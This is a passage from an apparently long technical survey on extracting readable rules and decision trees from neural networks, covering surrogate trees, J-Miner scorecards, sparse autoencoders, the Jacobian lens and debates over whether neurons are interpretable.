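A researcher can also ask a model about invented cases. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this to solve a common problem with trees, which is that few examples reach the lower tests. Their program, TREPAN, invents examples that satisfy all the tests on the path so far, has the network classify them, and considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each new test. It decides where to extend the tree with a priority score:

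priority = share of cases that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

TREPAN scores each leaf by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases where the tree disagrees with the model, and it extends the leaf with the highest score first. A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that only 10% reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN extends it before the other. The tree's tests can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

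| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree fitted to the data | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Average number of tests in the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA that helps switch genes on) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
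| Congressional voting records | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

A person could check any of these trees in a few minutes. On protein-coding DNA, the ordinary tree had 155 tests and was still slightly less accurate. But the networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units in a single layer.

Invented cases can also make a surrogate more faithful. TREPAN draws the value of each property separately, so in the hiring example it would invent licensed applicants who don't belong to the professional association. The network's answers would show whether it tests for the license or the membership. But some invented applicants could never exist, and the tree may waste tests on them.

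Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained decision trees to classify images of handwritten digits. Each test in a tree multiplies every pixel by a learned number, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. A tree eight tests deep identified 94.45% of digits correctly when trained only on the correct labels. Training it partly on a neural network's predictions raised this to 96.76%, because the network's probabilities carry more information than a label alone. The network itself reached 99.21%, so the better tree made about four times as many errors.

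To follow one digit through the tree, a reader has to examine eight learned patterns of pixels. Some are easy to interpret, such as one that detects the strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8, but nobody chose or named the patterns in advance. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, and they propose it as a replacement when decisions need explaining, not as a description of the network.

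The trees in Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, use parts that people can name, such as an animal's head or feet. The researchers first modified an image network so that each filter in its last convolutional layer responded to one body part. For each image, they then calculated a linear formula for how much each filter contributed to the score. They merged similar formulas step by step to form a tree. Its upper levels describe common patterns, such as standing birds, and its leaves describe single images.

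The upper levels are readable but lose most of the detail. For one network trained to recognise birds, the second level averaged five patterns. Using only those patterns, the tree classified 91.5% of images correctly, compared with 96.5% for the network. But the overlap between the filter contributions in the tree and those in the network was only 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap rose to 0.37 at the hundredth level, which had 430 patterns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is approximate, partly because filters sometimes respond to unrelated things and partly because each pattern leaves out minor parts.

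### J-Miner: a scorecard for a language model's decisions

Text is harder because the same meaning can appear in many different words. The closest result so far to a readable scorecard for a language model comes from Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*. They took Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of six yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting spam. (Fine-tuning means further training on examples of a task.) Their method then builds a rule for each classifier in four steps:

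1. Read the internals. At every position in the text, in ten of the model's layers, a tool called the Jacobian lens translates the internal state into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The program keeps the top three words each time.
2. Turn words into variables. A variable is 1 if its word turns up at any position in any of those layers, and 0 otherwise. The program excludes words that give away the label, such as "spam" or "toxic".
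3. Rank the variables. The program compares how often each variable is 1 when the classifier answers yes and when it answers no, and keeps the 16 with the largest gaps.
4. Fit a rule to the classifier's decisions, then freeze it and test it on new texts.

The gap in step 3 determines the fidelity of the best rule that uses one variable alone. If a variable is 1 for 85% of the messages classified as spam and 5% of the others, the gap is 0.8, and the best such rule has a fidelity of ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 90%, with both classes counted equally.

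Gao and colleagues fitted two kinds of rule. One is a Boolean rule, which joins at most five conditions with "and" and "or", where each condition requires a variable to be present or absent. The other is a scorecard:

z = b + w·c = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Here c lists the 16 variables, w gives each one a positive or negative weight, and b is the starting score. The scorecard outputs yes if z is above zero.

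| Task | 16 words taken from the text | One internal variable | Boolean rule | Scorecard with 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formal or informal writing | 78.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Toxic comments | 61.0% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment in short posts | 62.3% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
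| Sarcastic headlines | 66.3% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 71.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

All the figures are for fidelity on new texts. Always guessing the more common label would score between 50% and 57%, so the sarcasm scorecard closes less than half the gap between guessing and a perfect match. Adding variables raises its fidelity, but only to 82.8% with 64 variables.

In one example, the classifier labels the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" as negative. The variables "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are all on. "Amazing" has a positive weight, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it, and the total score is −2.255. Because the weights come from logistic regression, this score corresponds to a probability of about 9% that the classifier would label the post positive. Reversing the label would require adding more than 2.255 to the score. The Boolean rule also gives a negative label,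 because a positive one requires "bad" and "worse" to be off.

Neither "amazing" nor "worse" appears in the post. The lens produced "amazing" at the word "soooo", perhaps because people often stretch words when they praise something. This is typical, since across the six tasks a variable's name appeared in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable was on. When the researchers ignored those cases and refitted the weights, the scorecards lost almost no fidelity, averaging 88.6%, so they capture much more than keywords. But an auditor who saw "amazing: 1" could easily think that the post praised the film, so establishing what a variable means takes more work than reading its name.

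Some variables also come close to restating the verdict. A reader learns little from being told that a classifier called a post negative because its internal state suggested "bad". Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that the variables are more than a copy of a finished decision. Scorecards that used only the fifteenth layer matched 83% to 89% of final decisions on sentiment, film reviews and toxicity. Reading the label directly from the position where the model gives its answer matched only 55% to 60% at the same layer.

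### Whether the scorecard describes the classifier

A surrogate can match an accurate classifier just by being accurate itself, so a better test is whether it reproduces the classifier's mistakes. The six classifiers made 281 mistakes on the test texts, and the internal scorecards reproduced 186 of them, or 66.2%. Scorecards built from words in the text reproduced 50.9%. On the texts that the classifiers got right, the internal scorecards agreed with them about 90% of the time. The internal scorecards therefore capture something particular to these classifiers, but they are less reliable on the mistakes, which are the decisions an auditor most needs to understand.

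The weights provide less information about the classifier than they seem to. Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted new weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions. The new scorecards had a mean fidelity of 88.7%, compared with 88.8% for the originals, and reproduced 63.7% of the classifiers' mistakes. This is partly because the classifiers are usually right, so their decisions barely differ from the correct labels. Even so, checking whether a classifier gives too much weight to one consideration requires weights that distinguish the classifier's behavior from what the task requires.

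The procedure works just as well with other variables. The researchers repeated it on four tasks with features from sparse autoencoders, and with a simpler way of translating internal states into words. Mean fidelity was 91.7% with the autoencoder features and 90.8% with the simpler translation, compared with 89.9% with the Jacobian lens. Only 24 of the 64 variables from the simpler translation had complete English words as names, compared with 63 of 64 from the Jacobian lens. Using variables with readable names therefore lowered fidelity only slightly, but we can't tell from fidelity which set of variables the classifier uses.

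The researchers tested the scorecards most directly by deleting words. For each text, they took the active variable that contributed most to the score, deleted the words where the lens had detected it, and checked whether the classifier's own score moved in the direction the scorecard predicted. They compared this with deleting the same number of random words. On every task, the prediction was right more often for the chosen words, by an average of 12.45 percentage points.

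That advantage is real, but the predictions are still weak. On average, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction about 61% of the time for the chosen words and 48% for random ones. So the scorecard was wrong about the direction in roughly two cases out of five, even for its most important variable. The test also left out more than a third of the texts, including those where no variable was active and those where it would have deleted at least half the words.

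The test also doesn't isolate single variables. In one toxic comment, the lens detected "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13 and reversed its classification, as the scorecard predicted. But the deletion also switched off three other variables, so it doesn't show how much "hate" alone affected the score. To measure that, researchers would need to change only the internal state behind "hate".

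### Better agreement from worse evidence

Gao and colleagues also ran the scorecards without the classifiers. They kept the variables and weights fixed and trained a much smaller text model, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text. They trained a second version to predict both the variables and the classifier's verdict.

| Where the 16 variables come from | Agreement with the classifier | How well they match the classifier's internal variables (F1) |
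|---|---|---|
| The classifier's internals | 88.8% | – |
| Reader trained on the variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader trained on the variables and the verdict | 93.3% | 0.655 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the reader finds most of the variables that are on and rarely reports a variable as on when it is off. The second reader got an average of 4.2 of the 16 variables wrong, yet its final answers matched the classifier more often than answers based on the true variables did.

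This happened because the reader's mistakes, when they changed the score, moved it towards the classifier's verdict 91% of the time. They corrected the scorecard's answer on 8.3% of texts and made it wrong on 3.9%, a net gain of about 4.4 points. The effect was largest for sarcasm, where training on the verdict raised agreement from 84.8% to 89.3% while F1 fell from 0.466 to 0.363.

The first reader had the same tendency. For the Twilight post, it missed "amazing" and switched on seven extra negative variables, which lowered the score from −2.255 to −8.782. The verdict was still correct, but most of the evidence listed for it was wrong. A reader that reached its verdict first and then chose variables to match would produce similar errors.

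Of the experiments covered here, this one shows most clearly that fidelity can rise while faithfulness falls. An auditor who chose among the three versions by fidelity alone would pick the one with the least accurate evidence. The experiment also shows that a scorecard can calculate every verdict and still fail to explain it, if whatever supplies its inputs has already determined the answer.

### How far J-Miner's results extend

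Gao and colleagues tested classifiers with up to about 4 billion parameters. Mean fidelity across four tasks was 89.9% for the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 89.3% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 87.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to assume that larger models will be easier to summarise.

The texts were short, at most 512 tokens, and every classifier chose from a fixed list of labels. Results were mixed for tasks with more than two labels. Scorecards matched 99.3% of decisions on an easy task with three kinds of request, but only 66.0% on a three-way hate-speech task, where using words from the text gave a similar 65.3%.

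The rules also have a simpler form than the hiring procedure. The scorecard gives "bad" the same weight in every text, and the Boolean rule has branches but no weights, so neither is a layered weighting. The order of conditions in the Boolean rule also doesn't show the order of steps inside the model. J-Miner therefore supports the most modest version of the claim, a readable rule for a narrow classifier, and the rule is approximate.

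### Rules for individual neurons

Two other methods connect rules to specific parts of a network. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, studied a model with 66 million parameters that sorts posts from Twitter into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each emotion, they looked for neurons that were more active on posts of that kind, and gave each neuron a threshold t that maximised its purity:

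purity = share of posts with the emotion at or above t + share of other posts below t

A useless neuron scores about 1 and a perfect one scores 2. The method turns each chosen neuron into a yes-or-no test, records which combinations of answers occur for each emotion, and uses a decision tree to simplify those combinations.

Rules built from the last layer classified 80.58% of posts correctly, almost the same as the model's own 80.59%. The two could still differ on many posts, because each misclassifies about 19.4% of them. If those mistakes never overlapped, the rules and the model would disagree on nearly 39% of posts. Geng and colleagues did measure fidelity, the share of cases where the rules match the model's decision, on four small benchmarks with simpler networks, and it was between 90.3% and 92.7%.

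The rules for the last layer contain 114 combinations of neurons, most with four to six conditions. To make the rules readable, the researchers masked words and checked when this switched a combination off. For sadness, the main rule depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". The resulting word list identified sad posts with an F1 of 0.499, which is better than a standard emotion dictionary's 0.297 but still poor. The neurons probably respond to much that the list leaves out.

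In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) present MechaRule, which first intervenes on the model by replacing one internal activation with its average value while the model writes its answer. The method records which answers change, then fits a rule that predicts when an answer will change, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200".

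Testing tens of thousands of activations one at a time would be slow, so MechaRule replaces them in groups. If a group has little effect, the program discards all of it. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tests each half. Where the researchers could compare this method with an exhaustive search, it needed 2.14% as many tests and found 129 of the 133 activations with the strongest effects. However, some effects disappear when the program replaces many activations together, so it found only 791 of all 1,198 influential activations, and an account built this way would omit the rest.

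On arithmetic with numbers up to 299, MechaRule found 485 influential activations across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For 241 of them, it produced a rule that predicted the changes on new problems with a correlation of at least 0.70. The best evidence comes from Qwen2-7B, which solved 71.8% of the problems and had such rules for 114 of its 135 activations. Another 115 of the rules came from GPT-J, which solved only 2% of the problems.

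The success rate was much lower for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Only 158 of 1,264 influential activations had good rules. It is much less clear which properties of a prompt should appear in a rule about jailbreaks than which properties matter in arithmetic, where a number's size and last digit are obvious choices.

These rules have stronger causal support than J-Miner's because the researchers changed the activations themselves. But each rule describes only when disrupting one activation would change the model's answer, not how the model computes that answer. Sovrano and colleagues add that their evidence shows an activation is necessary under this kind of disruption, but not that it is sufficient or that the rule is the only correct one. The 241 separate rules also don't form a decision tree, because nothing specifies how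 they combine.

### Free text and agents

To fit a surrogate, a researcher needs outputs that can be compared, but a chatbot's reply could be almost any text. One solution is to ask a yes-or-no question about the reply. In the jailbreak experiments, an automated grader labeled whether each reply gave harmful help, and the rules predicted changes in that label. The same approach could produce a scorecard for whether a model refuses a request or recommends a product. Each scorecard would cover only one question, so even a collection of them would leave out much of what the model does.

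A surrogate can imitate an agent, a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions, if the agent chooses from a short list of actions. TREPAN has also produced trees for networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. But small disagreements accumulate over a series of actions. If a surrogate matched each choice 88.8% of the time and its errors were independent, it would match all of a ten-step sequence only about 30% of the time. After the first mismatch, the surrogate's action may also lead to a situation that the agent would never have reached, where fidelity measured on the agent's past choices is a poor guide.

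## Whether the parts inside a network have readable meanings

J-Miner's scorecards take their variables from inside the model, but the variable named "amazing" was active for a post that called a film bad. A decision tree for the model itself would need more reliable names. Researchers have found parts with readable meanings among single neurons, patterns that span many neurons, and patterns tied to words in the vocabulary, but they disagree about how much of a large model these parts account for.

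### Neurons with several jobs

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron for each consideration. If a hiring network had a neuron that was active only for licensed applicants, the decision tree could use that neuron's activation as its first test. Some neurons do behave like this. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In a well-known example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An applicant would struggle to challenge a rejection that depended on such a neuron, because nobody could say what it had detected.

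The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduces the idea by pointing out that 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each represented only one. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the concepts occur at once.

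Two neurons can store three features, for example, if each feature has its own pattern of activation:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 1 | 0 |
| References | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Experience | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A feature is read back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's row, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. An applicant with only a licence produces the activations (1, 0). The licence row then gives 1 and the other rows give 0, which is correct. With a licence and references, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the right features are read back, but at 0.5 instead of 1. With all three features, the activations cancel to (0, 0), so every feature reads 0. The first neuron is polysemantic because all three features affect it.

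A neuron can also look incoherent because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. The direction has one exact meaning, but an auditor who didn't know what entropy was would not recognize it.

### Sparse autoencoders

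If superposition is the problem, researchers need to undo the overlap before they can name anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. Researchers record a model's activations on a large collection of text and train the autoencoder to rewrite each record as a few features from a large dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the first step as

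f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where x is the list of activations at one position, f lists the strength of every feature in the dictionary, and g is traditionally the ReLU function. The other symbols are learned numbers. The second step rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1. In the classic version, training minimises

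loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some represented DNA sequences, some legal language and some Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The method also works on images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into clearer features.

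But the rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, partly because the penalty shrinks the features. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of s and a rebuilt strength of f. The loss is (s − f)² + λf, where λ sets the size of the penalty, and it is lowest at f = s − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature with strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 vanishes. Newer designs reduce this shrinkage, but some error remains, and that error has no readable meaning.

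Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much the error matters. When researchers replaced one layer's activations with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to do accurately. Even so, a decision tree would need features from many layers, and the errors could accumulate.

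The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for "holds a licence" and another for "nurse", with directions at right angles. A licensed nurse activates both with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary can add a "licensed nurse" feature that points halfway between them. This feature alone can rebuild the same activations with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the narrow feature, and the "licence" feature stays off for licensed nurses. Researchers call this absorption. They call it feature splitting when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. An auditor who saw that the "licence" feature was off for a nurse's application would wrongly conclude that the nurse had no licence, and a colleague using a different dictionary might find no such feature.

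Readable features don't prove that a network has learned anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. This may be because the input text already contains a good deal of structure, which a random network preserves. Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on an untrained network, as with the flexible mappings discussed earlier.

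Autoencoders have also disappointed in practice. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes beat them on practical tasks. A probe is a weighted sum of a model's raw activations, fitted to labelled examples of one concept. The team has since given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals, set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Staff at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, say in the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes did better than autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. If an autoencoder had one clean feature for harmful intent, that feature should have been enough to detect it. The information was probably spread across several features or lost in the reconstruction error.

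Probes can't replace a dictionary, though. Someone has to choose each concept in advance and label examples of it. A probe may also find information that the model stores but doesn't use. Even if a probe can recover an applicant's age from the activations, the employer doesn't know whether age affected the decision.

### Reading activations as words

The Jacobian lens, the source of J-Miner's variables, avoids the labelling problem by starting with words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026. They measure how a small change to the model's internal state at one layer affects its final state, from which it computes the probability of each word. They then average the effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

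J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the list after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. To read an internal state, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state tends to make the model produce, now or later, in an average context.

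In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. "Spider" is therefore a readable name for something the model uses. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

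The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. This is close to the second version of the claim, a readable trace of a single decision, although the steps of this problem were already known.

About 25 of these lens patterns are active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations, yet they have a large effect on reasoning. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of the middle step into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder, although the remainder was much larger. When they swapped the remainder while holding the lens patterns fixed, the rate fell to 6%.

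Other tasks hardly depend on the lens patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test with a Spanish passage. After researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens patterns at each position across a range of layers. When the range was wide, accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

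That is a reason for caution about J-Miner, whose classifiers also judge sentiment. The lens words may accompany a verdict without contributing much to it, which would fit the weak results Gao and colleagues got when they deleted words from the text. The evidence is indirect, because J-Miner used different models and the removal test left in place any word the model was about to output.

The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and even in later layers some lists make no sense to the researchers.

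### The claim that networks are already clean

Autoencoders and the lens are both based on the assumption that single neurons are poor units of analysis. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption was a mistake. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. He now thinks he and others misread that evidence. He calls his essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

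Cammarata first reinterprets the famous examples. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to Newsroom America (2026), a news site that summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, with the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He adds that they never showed another such circuit and that he knows of no other published example.

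The V shape makes the neuron coherent, but an auditor who had seen only the cat pictures would still name it "cat". A decision tree with a test called "cat" would then be wrong about every car.

Cammarata's second argument comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He trained a version with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons are now easy to interpret, and that the whole model is broadly legible. He attributes the earlier difficulty to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools.

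He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests the theory more directly. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories of related things. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence that image networks don't have to be unreadable. It is weaker evidence about models that companies have already trained, and it isn't direct evidence about language.

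Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar findings for models with up to trillions of parameters. Results from 2023 were much lower. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

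Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds uses related to its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see these uses as one job, even though the first and last look unrelated on their own.

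The percentages also depend on how weak an activation the audit counts. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to respond to unrelated things until the researchers noticed that it often activates when the next word is "boat". Their tool had missed this because it only examined preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

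Even the 90% figure is less encouraging for an audit than it sounds, because a neuron with one main meaning and several related ones doesn't give a clean yes-or-no test. If a "nursing" neuron also responds weakly to childcare, a decision tree needs a threshold for how strong an activation counts as nursing, and the result for some applicants will depend on that threshold.

Several prominent researchers were unconvinced. According to MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata himself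 said that some people had taken his claims too far. He doesn't consider the findings a full solution, and he regards the importance of combinations of neurons as an open question.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are less contradictory than they look. A person could know the main function of 90% of the neurons in a model and still be able to explain almost none of its answers, just as someone can look up every word in a contract and still not understand what it requires.

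### Later tests of the neurons

The promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups, which raised the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had either a single kind of use or one that far outweighed the rest.

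AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with guesses based on its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

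The 95% figure probably overstates how exact the descriptions are. If a neuron is described as "Colorado", the passages that activate it should be easy to tell apart from random ones, even if the neuron responds to several neighbouring states. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a better test. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

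Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's internal state, as well as what makes them fire. They found one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the Gospel writer John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a single consideration in a decision tree may correspond to a large group of neurons.

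In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features have the same weakness, so going back to neurons doesn't remove it.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and autoencoder features directly on grammar. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They then kept a small set of neurons working and fixed all the others at their average activation. The score is the share of the original preference that survives:

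share recovered = (preference with the set − preference with no set) / (preference of the full model − preference with no set)

If the full model's preference is 4.0, the kept neurons give 3.8, and holding every neuron constant gives 0, then the kept neurons recover 95% of the preference. About 200 neurons recovered nearly all of the preference, and holding those 200 constant removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, since they are the model's own parts. There is now a good case for trying neurons first.

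Larger models are harder to audit. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit from the Goodfire paper to 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. At that rate, a 500-token job application would involve 143 million activations. No auditor could check them all, even with a perfect description of each neuron. The post doesn't test Cammarata's 90% claim; a separate study of that is still to come.

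The choice of text may also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the Goodfire results need testing on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

Neurons also don't cover the whole network, because attention modules don't have neurons of this kind. On the podcast page for Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will need several tools, with a different one for attention. He also describes concepts that span several dimensions, such as a rabbit whose ears and face are represented in different places within one small region of the activations. A decision tree could test whether the rabbit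 is present, but a single yes-or-no answer would leave out its position and parts.

### From names to rules

Without readable parts, a tree's tests would be sums that nobody can interpret, like those in the exact conversions of small networks. But naming the parts isn't enough to determine the tree. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own lens. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how the model relates them.

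The number of rules a model could be using grows very quickly with the number of considerations it represents. Suppose an auditor knows that a hiring model represents whether an applicant has a licence, good references and enough experience. There are eight kinds of applicant, and the model could accept or reject each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. One requires all three, another accepts any two, and another ignores references. With 16 considerations, as in J-Miner's scorecards, there are 2^65,536 possible rules. To find the one the model uses, researchers have to trace which parts affect which others, and by how much.

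## Tracing how internal parts combine into one decision

Attribution graphs are the closest researchers have come to a tree with weights for a single decision by a large model. Each graph shows which features were active when the model chose one token, with a number on every link between them. Anthropic published the method in March 2025. Researchers have used it to find real intermediate steps, but the effects of these steps mostly add up in parallel instead of forming a sequence of tests. On most prompts, the graphs don't give a satisfying explanation of the model's choice.

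### How to build an attribution graph

The method, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it, has six main steps:

1. Substitute readable parts. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the modules that contain the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a module's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations, so it can stand in for the computation. The model with these substitutes is the replacement model.
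2. Correct it for one prompt. At each layer and position, the researchers add an error term, which is whatever the substitute got wrong. They also freeze the attention shares at the values the original model used. The corrected version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
3. Calculate the links between features.
4. Prune the features and links that had little influence on the output.
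5. Group features that play the same role, such as several that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. People do this by hand.
6. Test the result by changing those features in the original model.

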